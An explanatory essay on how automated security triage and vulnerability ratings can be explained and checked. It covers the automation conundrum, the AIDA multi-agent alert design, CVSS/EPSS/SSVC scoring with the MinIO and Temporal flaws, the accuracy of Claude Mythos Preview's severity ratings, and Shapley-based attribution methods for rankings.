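Later research on this problem uses the term "situation awareness", which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they must. It names computer security among the fields affected.

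The engineer Mica Endsley, who proposed the conundrum, adds in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that learned systems make the problem worse. They contain no distinct rules for a user to study, and some of them keep changing, so even an accurate understanding goes out of date. For example, the scores of the Sophos model described earlier shift as analysts change how they treat similar alerts.

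This may not hold outside the laboratory. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise an earlier analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people did better and had less work as long as the automation functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when it failed. Hardly any of those studies used real operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested real operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no such trade-off.

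Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not really test the effect, because the failure was in a plant valve and the automated procedures that the crews relied on kept working. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to explanations, because these experiments measured whether people could take over a task, not whether they could work out why a system made a past decision. People may also have less knowledge to lose than the argument requires. In the field study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts still sorted alarms by hand, yet most of their explanations for correct decisions missed the root cause.

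### Independence or complexity?

Two imaginary systems help separate the effects of independence from those of complexity. In the first, the formula closes alerts with nobody watching. In the second, an agent does its own research, but a person approves every verdict before it takes effect.

| Difficulty | Simple formula, nobody watching | Complex agent, a person approves each verdict |
|---|---|---|
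| Many steps | No | Yes |
| System chooses its evidence | No | Yes |
| Nobody looks at closed alerts | Yes | No, if the person really checks |
| Too much to read | Yes, but the formula explains every case | Yes, unless the queue moves at the person's pace |
| Scattered record | No | Yes |
| Lost knowledge | Yes | Less, because the person still judges alerts |

A system's complexity determines how hard its reasons are to find, while independence mainly affects whether anyone asks for them. The formula runs alone, so its errors may go unnoticed for months, but once somebody asks about one, a line of arithmetic explains it. The agent's decisions are hard to explain even when a person supervises it, because someone who approves a verdict has not seen the searches that the agent failed to make.

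Autonomy and complexity are easy to confuse, partly because some writers include complexity in the definition of autonomy. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, uses "automation" for systems that follow programmed rules, such as thermostats, and reserves "autonomous" for systems that can learn and whose behaviour is not directly predictable. In that usage, autonomous systems are hard to explain almost by definition. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so under their definition, the claim that autonomous systems are hard to explain has to be shown case by case.

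The separation isn't perfect, because an agent that chooses its own searches makes some decisions without approval, even if a person confirms the final verdict. The person could also approve each search, but would then be doing much of the investigation that the agent was supposed to take over.

### Agents write more down than older models did

The strongest objection to this argument is that agents leave more records than the systems they replace. A trained model may output only a number, such as 0.07, while an agent leaves its searches, their results and a written justification. On this view, the move to agents has made decisions easier to reconstruct.

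Tsegai and colleagues needed such records to discover the problem with empty searches. They analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and checked the results with a second program that shared no code with the first. But they also had the right answer for every alert, which an operator doesn't have. The pattern they found across thousands of investigations makes an empty search a likely reason for any one dismissal, but doesn't prove that it was the reason.

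A long record also needs organising before it is much use. When Deng and colleagues gave language models the full log of a failed run and asked for the decisive error in one go, the models named the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases. The same models reached 49% to 53% when given a map of which steps relied on which, even though the logs already contained the necessary information. Additional information also made human operators perform worse in some of the studies in Bhaskara's review, although the studies generally found that operators performed better when they could see an agent's reasoning.

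AIDA, the design with which Tsegai and colleagues cut the miss rate to 3.1%, organises the record while the agents are still working. It divides the job among four parts:

- The Strategist decides what evidence to collect. It must then commit itself to a verdict in writing, and cite the evidence for it, before any review begins.
- The Executor, an ordinary program without a language model, runs the searches. It records an empty result differently from a search that failed to run.
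- The Adversary reads the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
- The Judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of an innocent explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it.

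Everything goes into a ledger where the parts can add entries but not overwrite them. One alert concerned a successful login to an email account. The Strategist classified seven logins from one address within three minutes as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, on the grounds that they were too close together for a human user. The Adversary objected that no login had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge closed the alert. An analyst can learn far more from this exchange than from a score of 0.07.

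AIDA missed only seven attacks. It sent 18.4% of the alerts to people, but even a perfect system would have sent nearly as many, because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks.

The debate between the agents removed false alarms but did not catch the extra attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. Every investigation also ended in the first round, so the Strategist must already have identified all 218 attacks that AIDA caught.

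Its instructions may explain much of this. They warn that wrongly dismissing an alert is worse than raising a false alarm, and tell the Strategist to try other searches when the first ones find little. They also state that a lack of supporting records is not evidence that an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues tested no variant that removed these instructions or the ledger, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The model also matters, since the same design caught only about 9% of the attacks in a subset of 300 alerts when it used the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

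AIDA is at least as independent as the five designs it outperformed, since no person approves its dismissals. Letting agents close alerts alone therefore did not make the high miss rates in the first test unavoidable. How designers organise the work matters at least as much as whether agents act alone.

This result is about accuracy, however, and an accurate system can still be opaque. Tsegai and colleagues did not test whether the reasons in the ledger are faithful, and they left to future work the question of whether analysts can use it to review or overrule a decision. Two versions of AIDA, running on different models, had the same numbers of correct and incorrect decisions on the 300 alerts but disagreed about two of them, and the scores don't show why.

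The ledger can also contain more information than an agent saw when making a decision. The Strategist receives its latest search result in full but only short summaries of earlier ones, so an analyst who finds a detail in the ledger can't assume that the Strategist took it into account.

A second scenario shows the opposite problem, a ledger that contains too little. AIDA missed one malicious alert there, from a sweep in which the attacker tried many web addresses in turn. The Strategist searched for the address named in the alert. That address appeared only once in the sweep, so the search returned only the original alert, and the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge all agreed to dismiss it. An analyst reading the ledger would see a search, a result and a unanimous verdict, just as in a correct dismissal. To discover the mistake, she would have to think of a search that AIDA hadn't run,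 such as one for everything else from the same source.

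## Severity ratings and the assumptions they hide

Each finding in the invented queue arrives with a severity score, which the formula uses as is. Someone has to assign that score, and for a flaw in a program, it depends heavily on what the attacker must already have for the attack to work. A score of 9 alone doesn't show what the scorer assumed about that.

### How bad, how likely, how soon

Severity is how much harm a flaw could do. Likelihood is the chance that someone will exploit it, and urgency is how soon a particular organisation should act. A milder flaw that criminals are already using can be more urgent than a severe one that never attracts an attacker.

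Security teams have a separate scheme for each of these. A flaw in MinIO, a program that stores files across several machines, has results from all three. The flaw, which became public on 11 May 2026, let anyone with the cluster's master ("root") credential read files outside the storage area.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 9.0 are Critical, from 7.0 High, from 4.0 Medium, and anything lower is Low. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attack would work and what it would damage. In version 3.1 each answer stands for a number, and for MinIO the arithmetic is short:

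- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 (works over a network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.27 (high privileges needed) × 0.85 (no action by a user) ≈ 1.23
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 (serious loss of confidentiality) ≈ 3.60

The sum, 4.83, rounds up to 4.9, the Medium score in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-42600*. If the attack needed no privileges, its privileges value would rise from 0.27 to 0.85 and the score would be 7.5, or High. Under version 4.0, which uses more metrics, the MinIO vulnerability scores 6.9, still Medium. Exploitability measures how hard the attack is, not how likely anyone is to try it.

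The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a trained model that estimates the probability of someone exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days, based on facts such as the flaw's age and whether attack code is public. EPSS gives the MinIO flaw a probability under 1%, according to Genevois Informatique (2026). EPSS only covers flaws that already have a CVE, an identifier in the public register, so it can't help rank newly discovered flaws.

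Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action. The version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has four questions. Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? Could they automate the attack? Would it give them partial or total control? How much would the damage hurt the organisation's mission and the public? MITRE's *MinIO* (2026) records that CISA answered the first three for MinIO with "none", "no" and "partial". With those answers, the result is "Track" whatever the answer to the fourth, which means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule. If attacks began, an organisation with a lot at stake would move to "Attend" and fix it sooner.

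### What happened to the Mythos ratings

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in open-source software. The model first ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws, and agents start on the highest-ranked files. Another Mythos agent then checks whether each reported flaw is "real and interesting". Anthropic sends the most severe flaws to outside experts before it tells the software's maintainers. The model's priorities therefore affect which code gets searched and which flaws a person looks at.

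By 22 May 2026 the search had produced 23,019 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 as real, or 90.8%, according to Anthropic (2026). By 2 November, with other Claude models also contributing, the total had reached 37,966 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009.

An AI system may find a real flaw but misjudge its severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated High or Critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as High or Critical. The other 493, or 31% of the real flaws, were less severe than Mythos had estimated.

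Echo, a company that sells software security, compared Mythos's ratings of 27 flaws that had CVEs with later scores from maintainers and independent scorers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports the totals:

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Later scores | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Fourteen ratings differed from the later scores, and in 13 of those cases Mythos had rated the flaw too high. Only one of the eight flaws it rated Critical kept that rating. Echo benefits if customers believe that judging flaws is now harder than finding them, but anyone can check individual cases in the public records.

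### Temporal and MinIO

Temporal runs long business processes, called workflows, and keeps different users' workflows in separate namespaces. Mythos found code that let someone in one namespace tamper with workflows in another, and rated the flaw Critical. The company behind Temporal scored it 2.3, or Low. According to the company's description in NIST's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, the attacker needs permission to write in a namespace on the same cluster and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows. The server must also allow its internal components to act across namespaces.

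Mythos's own report, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), lists none of these as a condition. It names an internal component that treats every request as coming from an administrator. Mythos had therefore found the fact behind the last condition, but it described that fact only as part of how the attack works and didn't mention that some installations might not be set up that way. The report doesn't show whether Mythos knew about the workflow identifiers. Mythos worked from the code alone, without running the attack. A trial run would probably have exposed that condition, because the attacker has to specify a workflow.

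Temporal's entry in the public register dates from 1 April 2026, five weeks before Anthropic sent the report, so Temporal was not correcting Mythos. The conditions do not explain the whole difference, because Temporal also scored the damage as low, even though the flaw let an attacker delete other users' workflows. A company has an obvious reason to prefer low scores for its own product, and NIST, which maintains the database, had not added its own score.

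Mythos rated the MinIO flaw Critical, an outside security firm lowered the rating to High, and MinIO itself lowered it to Medium. The main condition for the attack is that the attacker must have the root credential, which the machines in a cluster use to recognise one another. Anyone who has that credential already controls the stored data. The attack also works only on clusters of several machines, and it only lets the attacker read files.

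We can no longer check whether Mythos overlooked the credential or knew about it and gave it little weight. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) shows only that the company withdrew the report on 19 August 2026. Ignoring the credential raises the CVSS score only to 7.5, which is still below Critical, so Mythos either also misjudged the damage or did not use the CVSS formula.

MinIO's Medium rating is also open to question. According to its advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *MinIO vulnerable to Path Traversal via msgpack Body in `ReadMultiple` Storage-REST Endpoint*, the attack can reach files across the whole host machine if MinIO runs in a container with full administrator rights, which was long the default for the official container image. Yet the published score counts no harm to systems beyond MinIO. The same score also covers installations where the attacker can read only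 files that belong to MinIO's account.

### How 89% and 48% can both be right

Anthropic had published a much higher rate of agreement before Echo's comparison. On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with 89% of its severity ratings and were within one level in 98% of cases. In Echo's comparison, only 13 of 27 ratings (48%) matched.

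The mix of ratings explains some of the gap. Anthropic (2026) publishes a comparison of 1,868 ratings by Claude models with those of outside firms, up to 2 November:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated lower | Firm rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

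Overall agreement was 88.0%, mainly because most of the findings were rated High. Agreement was far lower for Critical ratings, which made up 30% of Echo's sample but only 16% of this one. This difference can't account for Echo's result, because at the agreement rates in the table, about 22 of its 27 ratings should have matched, and only 13 did.

How findings enter the table probably matters more. The table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to High and Critical ones, so a finding that a firm has downgraded to Medium is less likely to appear. The May figures support this. By then, reviewers had moved 493 real findings from High or Critical to a lower rating, but the November table has only 57 such cases. Most of the 493 seem to be missing, which makes the agreement look better than it was.

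The reviewers also differed. If the contractors saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, it may have influenced them. Maintainers know more about how people install their software, and Anthropic says they often apply project-specific severity rules that Claude doesn't have. When ratings disagree, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer.

Some disagreement is normal even between people. NIST has compared its own answers to the CVSS questions with those of other scorers, using 40 flaws and eight questions each time. It matched Apache on 78.4% of the answers in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 03/06/2026* (2026) and GitHub on 75.0% in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025). Differences of this kind could explain some of Echo's 14 mismatches, but they would not normally put 13 on the same side. (Seven of the 13 were Critical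 ratings, which can only be wrong by being too high.)

The raters may not all have been rating the same thing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact, whereas a CVSS score also depends on how hard the attack is. If Claude rated only the possible damage, a Critical rating for Temporal is easier to understand. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complains that Anthropic publishes the ratings without the CVSS answers behind them, so outsiders can't tell what drove the high ones.

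Ratings that are too low are harder to find, for the same reason as wrongly closed alerts. In the November table, firms raised 38 of the 438 Medium and Low ratings to High or Critical, including three that went from Low straight to Critical. The 438 were not a random sample, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. But by May, Mythos had rated 16,817 candidates Medium or Low, which reviewers will probably see last. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected on related grounds that the 89% figure reveals little unless Anthropic also publishes the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

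### What should come with a rating

A maintainer who receives only the word "Critical" can disagree with it but has nothing specific to correct. The two advisories contain what the ratings lacked:

| | Temporal | MinIO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's starting position | A user of another namespace on the same cluster | Anyone who can reach the cluster over the network |
| What the attacker must have | Permission to write in that namespace, and the victim's workflow identifiers | The root credential |
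| Installations affected | Those whose internal components can act across namespaces | Clusters of several machines |
| Possible damage | Signalling, resetting or deleting workflows | Reading MinIO's files, or the host's files in some containers |

The entries would have been useful even if Mythos had gotten some of them wrong. If it had written "no credential needed" for MinIO, a maintainer could have spotted the error in a minute and known that the rating was too high. If it had instead written "root credential needed" and still chosen Critical, the dispute would have been about how much that condition matters.

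Such a list makes a rating easier to check, but it may not reflect how the model chose the rating. A model could list all the right conditions and still have chosen Critical because the flaw resembled famous ones.

### Rules short enough to read

One way around that problem is to calculate the rating with a rule that people can read, instead of having the model assign it. SSVC and the formula in the invented queue are both rules of this kind. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can understand directly, not on black boxes with explanations added.

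Part of her argument concerns faithfulness. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, but one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader doesn't know whether the case at hand is one of them.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from Florida, a three-line rule using only age, sex and number of past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin argues that when many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple, though she accepts that finding it can take more work.

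Her evidence is strongest for data that comes as a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and past offences. With a software flaw, someone first has to read the code and decide whether an attacker needs privileges. If Mythos makes that decision, people can read the rule but not how Mythos arrived at the inputs. A wrong "none" under privileges would give MinIO a precise and official-looking 7.5. CISA's answers for MinIO are also single words, with no reasons given.

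A readable rule still leaves much less to explain, even though the objection is correct. It replaces one broad judgement with a few narrow ones, each of which a maintainer can test against the software. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, where a typing mistake in one of many inputs can change a defendant's score unnoticed. To check a flaw's score, the maintainer would also need to know which code or search an answer came from, which no scoring rule provides.

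A readable rule may still lack a justification. The CVSS formula counts "high privileges" as 0.27 without giving a reason, and a value of 0.4 would have made MinIO's score 5.5. SSVC avoids such numbers, but somebody still had to choose the action at the end of each branch. Its last question, about the organisation's mission, can't be answered from the code. Mythos could read every line of MinIO without learning whether a particular company uses it to store old holiday photos or patient records.

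## Dividing a rank among its inputs

A rule can be short enough to read and still leave the operator unsure how much each input mattered. In the invented queue, A's priority of 19 comes from a severity of 8, an exposure of 1 and an asset value of 1. Asset value adds 3 points, and severity and exposure together add the other 16. Because exposure doubles severity, the formula alone doesn't show how many of those 16 points to attribute to each.

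Feature attribution methods divide a score or a rank among the inputs that produced it. Engineers mostly use them on trained models too large to read, but they work the same way on a one-line formula, where readers can check every step by hand.

### Shapley values

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who may achieve more together than separately. In a ranking system, the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings.

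The method needs a baseline to compare the finding with. Suppose the baseline is an unremarkable finding with a severity of 4, an exposure of 0 and an asset value of 0. Its priority is 4 × 1 + 0 = 4, so A is 15 points ahead. To divide the 15 points, we change the baseline's inputs to A's one at a time and record how much each change adds. The amounts depend on the order, because raising severity from 4 to 8 adds 4 points while the machine is unexposed but 8 points once exposure doubles the severity term. Shapley's solution is to average each input's contribution over every possible order.

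| Order of changes | Severity adds | Exposure adds | Asset value adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, exposure, asset value | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Severity, asset value, exposure | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Exposure, severity, asset value | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Exposure, asset value, severity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Asset value, severity, exposure | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Asset value, exposure, severity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 3 |

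In symbols, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$. The formula gives the score $v(S)$ when the inputs in $S$ have A's values and the rest have the baseline's. The bracket is therefore the amount $i$ adds to the group's score, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. For severity there are four possible groups: no inputs (weight 1/3), exposure alone (1/6), asset value alone (1/6) and both (1/3). Multiplying the amount severity adds to each group by that group's weight and summing gives 4/3 + 8/6 + 4/6 + 8/3 = 6, as in the table.

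The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only division that meets four conditions, which *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) restates for rankings. The shares must add up to the whole difference. An input that never changes the score gets nothing. Two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. If an input adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever the other inputs are, its share in the first model can't be smaller. The conditions don't determine which baseline to use.

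SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee popularised in 2017, usually averages over many baselines. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) defines SHAP's value for a group of inputs as the average output when those inputs keep their values and the others are drawn at random.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of a finding, runs each one through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Around A, the weight on asset value would be 3. The weight on severity would fall between 1 and 2, depending on the mix of copies, because a point of severity is worth 2 on the exposed copies and 1 on the others. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, uses LIME's fitting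 procedure with a particular rule for how much each copy counts.

### A against B

The division into 6, 6 and 3 explains why A scores higher than an unremarkable finding. But the operator wanted to know why A came before B, so the natural baseline is B.

B has a severity of 9, an exposure of 0 and a priority of 12, so A's lead is 7. The two have the same asset value, which leaves only two changes to make and two orders to make them in:

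- Severity first: lowering it from 9 to 8 takes the priority from 12 to 11, a loss of 1. Exposure then takes it from 11 to 19, a gain of 8.
- Exposure first: the priority goes from 12 to 21, a gain of 9. Lowering severity then takes it from 21 to 19, a loss of 2.

On average, severity contributes −1.5 and exposure 8.5. The formula and A's inputs haven't changed, but severity, which contributed +6 when A was compared with the unremarkable finding, now counts against A. Both answers are correct, and an operator who sees only "severity: +6" or "severity: −1.5" can't interpret the number without knowing what A was compared with.

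It might seem simpler to explain every finding against one standard baseline and subtract. That gives a third answer:

| Input | A against the baseline | B against the baseline | Difference | A against B directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Exposure | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Asset value | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The subtraction suggests that severity helped A beat B, although B is more severe. Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, warns that this shortcut can bring in effects of the baseline that have nothing to do with the pair, and recommends dividing the gap between the two items directly among the inputs.

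The column for B is also flawed. It gives exposure zero points because neither B nor the baseline is exposed. An operator who asked why B was last would see that severity added 5 points and asset value added 3, but not that B was last because it was unexposed.

Even the direct comparison involves a choice. Cheng points out that when two inputs multiply, there is more than one way to divide the fixed gap between two items. For A and B, the splits −1 and 8, −2 and 9, and −1.5 and 8.5 all add up to 7. Shapley's average treats the two orders equally, which is reasonable, but the ranking system doesn't require it. Cheng proves that, for smoothly varying scores, the order of the changes is irrelevant if and only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input. Asset value therefore got 3 points in all six orders, while the shares of severity and exposure varied between 4 and 8.

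### From scores to ranks

The methods described so far divide a score among its inputs, but a score can change without affecting the order. If A's severity rose from 8 to 9, its priority score would rise from 19 to 21, and A would still be first. Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, argue that methods built for scores are therefore inadequate for rankings, where each item's place depends on all the others.

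The remedy keeps Shapley's averaging, but instead of an item's score it can divide the item's rank, its presence in the top few, or its position relative to one other item. In a queue of three, put the unremarkable finding in A's place, with C on 13 and B on 12, and it comes third. Giving it either A's severity or A's exposure raises its score to 8, and adding A's asset value raises that to 11, so it stays third. It moves to first only with both severity and exposure, which raise its score to 16. The two places that A gains therefore divide into one for severity, one for exposure and none for asset value, which had received a fifth of the points when the score was divided.

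For B, this method gives three zeros. The unremarkable finding would also have come last, so B has no places to divide. (ShaRP normally draws its baselines from the other items in the list, which makes this less likely in a long queue.)

Pliatsika and colleagues found similar differences in a real ranking of 189 American computer science departments by publications in four areas. Texas A&M is 34th. Interdisciplinary work contributes most to its score and theory lowers it, but when they divide its rank instead of its score, systems research contributes most and theory helps slightly. They also show that the weights in a readable formula can be a poor guide to importance. In an invented list of college applicants, grades and test scores each have a weight of 0.4 and the essay only 0.2, yet sorting by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order.

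To compare two items, ShaRP uses one as the baseline for the other, as in the comparison of A with B. Georgia Tech ranks just above Stanford despite being weaker in three of the four areas, and ShaRP correctly attributes this to Georgia Tech's strength in systems. By the library's convention, the shares add up to half the difference between the two items rather than the full difference.

Other methods explain the whole list at once. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) blanks out the same inputs for every item and measures how closely the new order matches the original, usually using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of items that keep their original order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for an identical ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

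For the queue, we replace blanked-out values with those of the unremarkable finding. With everything blanked out, the three findings tie and tau is 0. Severity alone gives the order B, A, C, which has one pair right and two wrong, so tau is −1/3. Exposure alone ties A and C ahead of B, so tau is 2/3. Using both restores the order A, C, B, and tau is 1. Adding severity therefore lowers tau by 1/3 if it comes first and raises it by 1/3 if it comes second. The last row below shows the averages, next to the earlier results.

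| Quantity divided | Severity | Exposure | Asset value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 15 points above the baseline | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| A's 7 points above B | −1.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| A's rise from third place to first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Match with the order A, C, B (tau of 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Severity and asset value both get zero in the last row, for different reasons. Asset value is the same for all three findings, so it could not have affected their order. Severity put A above C but also pushed B up, against the final order, and the two effects cancelled out. An input with a zero share may therefore still have affected the order.

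Heuss and colleagues wanted results like the zero for asset value. In one of their tests, an invented hiring model puts anyone who lacks the minimum requirements at the bottom of the list, but every candidate on the list meets them. Ordinary SHAP rates the requirements as the most important input because each candidate's score depends on them. RankingSHAP gives them a share close to zero because they don't affect the order of candidates who all meet them.

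Chowdhury and colleagues instead divide the quality of the ranking, measured by how near the top it places the relevant items. They object that RankingSHAP breaks Shapley's conditions. Heuss and colleagues maintain that it inherits them because it is ordinary SHAP applied to a new quantity. Much of this dispute seems to be about which quantity the shares should add up to. For a security team, the more practical difference is that measuring quality requires knowing which findings are real threats. The resulting shares also show which inputs made the order good, which is closer to justifying the order than to explaining what caused it.

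The "players" can also be things other than inputs. *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) studies a program that answers questions from an incomplete database of facts. For each part of a question, the program can either look up recorded facts or use a trained model to infer missing ones. The method counts how many places an answer gains from inference and divides that number among the parts of the question. Suppose someone asks for drugs that doctors prescribe for diabetes and that cause kidney toxicity, and insulin ranks high. If the first part's share were 10 places and the second's were 450, the user could see that the result depends on a false association with kidney damage.

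In one of their real cases, the question was which films came from distributors owned by Time Warner, and the answer was *The Animatrix*. The database listed the film's distributor but not that Time Warner owned it. The distribution part of the question got +9,963 places and the ownership part got −166, although one would expect inference to have helped with the ownership part. The split came out this way because the model had reached the film through similar companies that the database did list as Time Warner's.

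Abbasi and Heindorf tested the shares by switching the part with the highest share back to plain lookup. On one type of question with three conditions, the average of 1 ÷ rank for the correct answers fell by 0.37, compared with 0.22 when the best rival method chose the part. The test somewhat favours their method, because the Shapley value includes that same switch in its average.

### Where the shares become unreliable

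The choice of baseline matters most. If the unremarkable finding had a severity of 8, severity would have received none of A's points. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an input may look important merely because its value is far from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment with a related method in which two common baselines, all zeros and the average, gave most inputs in the same case contributions of opposite sign. It counts this as a failure only if researchers conceal their baseline or present their result as the only correct one. That seems right, and the baseline is easier to choose for rankings because the rival item is an obvious one. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) similarly explains house valuations by comparing each home with similar ones, much as an appraiser would.

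Linked inputs are harder to handle. Suppose the company's inventory automatically gives every exposed machine an asset value of 1. The usual method still changes each input separately, so asset value keeps its 3 points, but the method also scores exposed machines with an asset value of 0, which this company cannot have. A second method changes asset value along with exposure, so exposure gets the 3 points in the half of the orders where it comes before asset value. A's shares become 6 for severity, 7.5 for exposure and 1.5 for asset value. *RelShap* (2026) works through a similar case, in which half the share of the dependent input moves to the input that determines it.

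The first method describes the formula's arithmetic, and the second also reflects how the inputs are related in the company's data. An operator who asks what the formula did should probably get the first. But the first method can give a trained model combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data, and the model may behave erratically on them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that widely used tools default to this method and that it can inflate the apparent importance of correlated inputs. People may not mind these problems, since analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest marks for clarity to a version that treats every input as independent, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

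Redundant inputs can also receive credit. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and the third influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds no information about the outcome, but it can still receive a positive share of the credit.

Dividing a rank exactly can also take a lot of computing time, because the number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each added input. Three inputs have 8 possible groups, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. With ten inputs and 3,546 people to rank, Pliatsika and colleagues needed about 33 minutes to divide one person's rank exactly. Using only 20 comparison people and reusing stored results cut this to 9.45 seconds. At that speed, explaining all 4,330 of an average organisation's daily alerts would take more than 11 hours, though a team could explain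 only the alerts that somebody asks about. On average, the faster method's shares added up to within about 20 places of the correct rank. This checks only the total, so the individual shares could be further off.

Sampling can't always be avoided. Standke and colleagues divide a ranking among the weights in its formula instead of the inputs. They prove that exact answers to several common questions become intractable as the number of weights grows, while random sampling still gives usable estimates. However, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how two sampling runs on the same case can produce different explanations.

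Finally, an input's share does not predict how much the score would change if the input changed. Exposure's share of A's score is 6, but disconnecting A's machine from the internet would lower the score by 8, from 19 to 11. The share is smaller because it is an average that includes steps in which severity was still 4, a value A never had.

With a trained model, the gap between an input's share and its effect in the world can be wider. The model may have learned to rely on exposure only because the exposed machines in its training data had careless owners. Attribution would rightly credit exposure with the high score, but taking a machine offline would not make its owner more careful. Another model could be just as accurate while relying on different inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes this situation as common.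 A large share is therefore much weaker evidence about the threat than about the model that produced the score.

### Attribution and agents

All these methods start from a fixed list of inputs, or at least of parts. An agent instead produces a sequence of searches, results and decisions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attribution can work on such sequences.

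The researchers first tried the method on a task that suits it, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT with two small models. They altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the same words stayed important, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that the order of importance did not change. The correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word or word pair, and 0.61 for a small neural network. The paper's summary reports only the 0.86. Both figures measure how stable the explanations are, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

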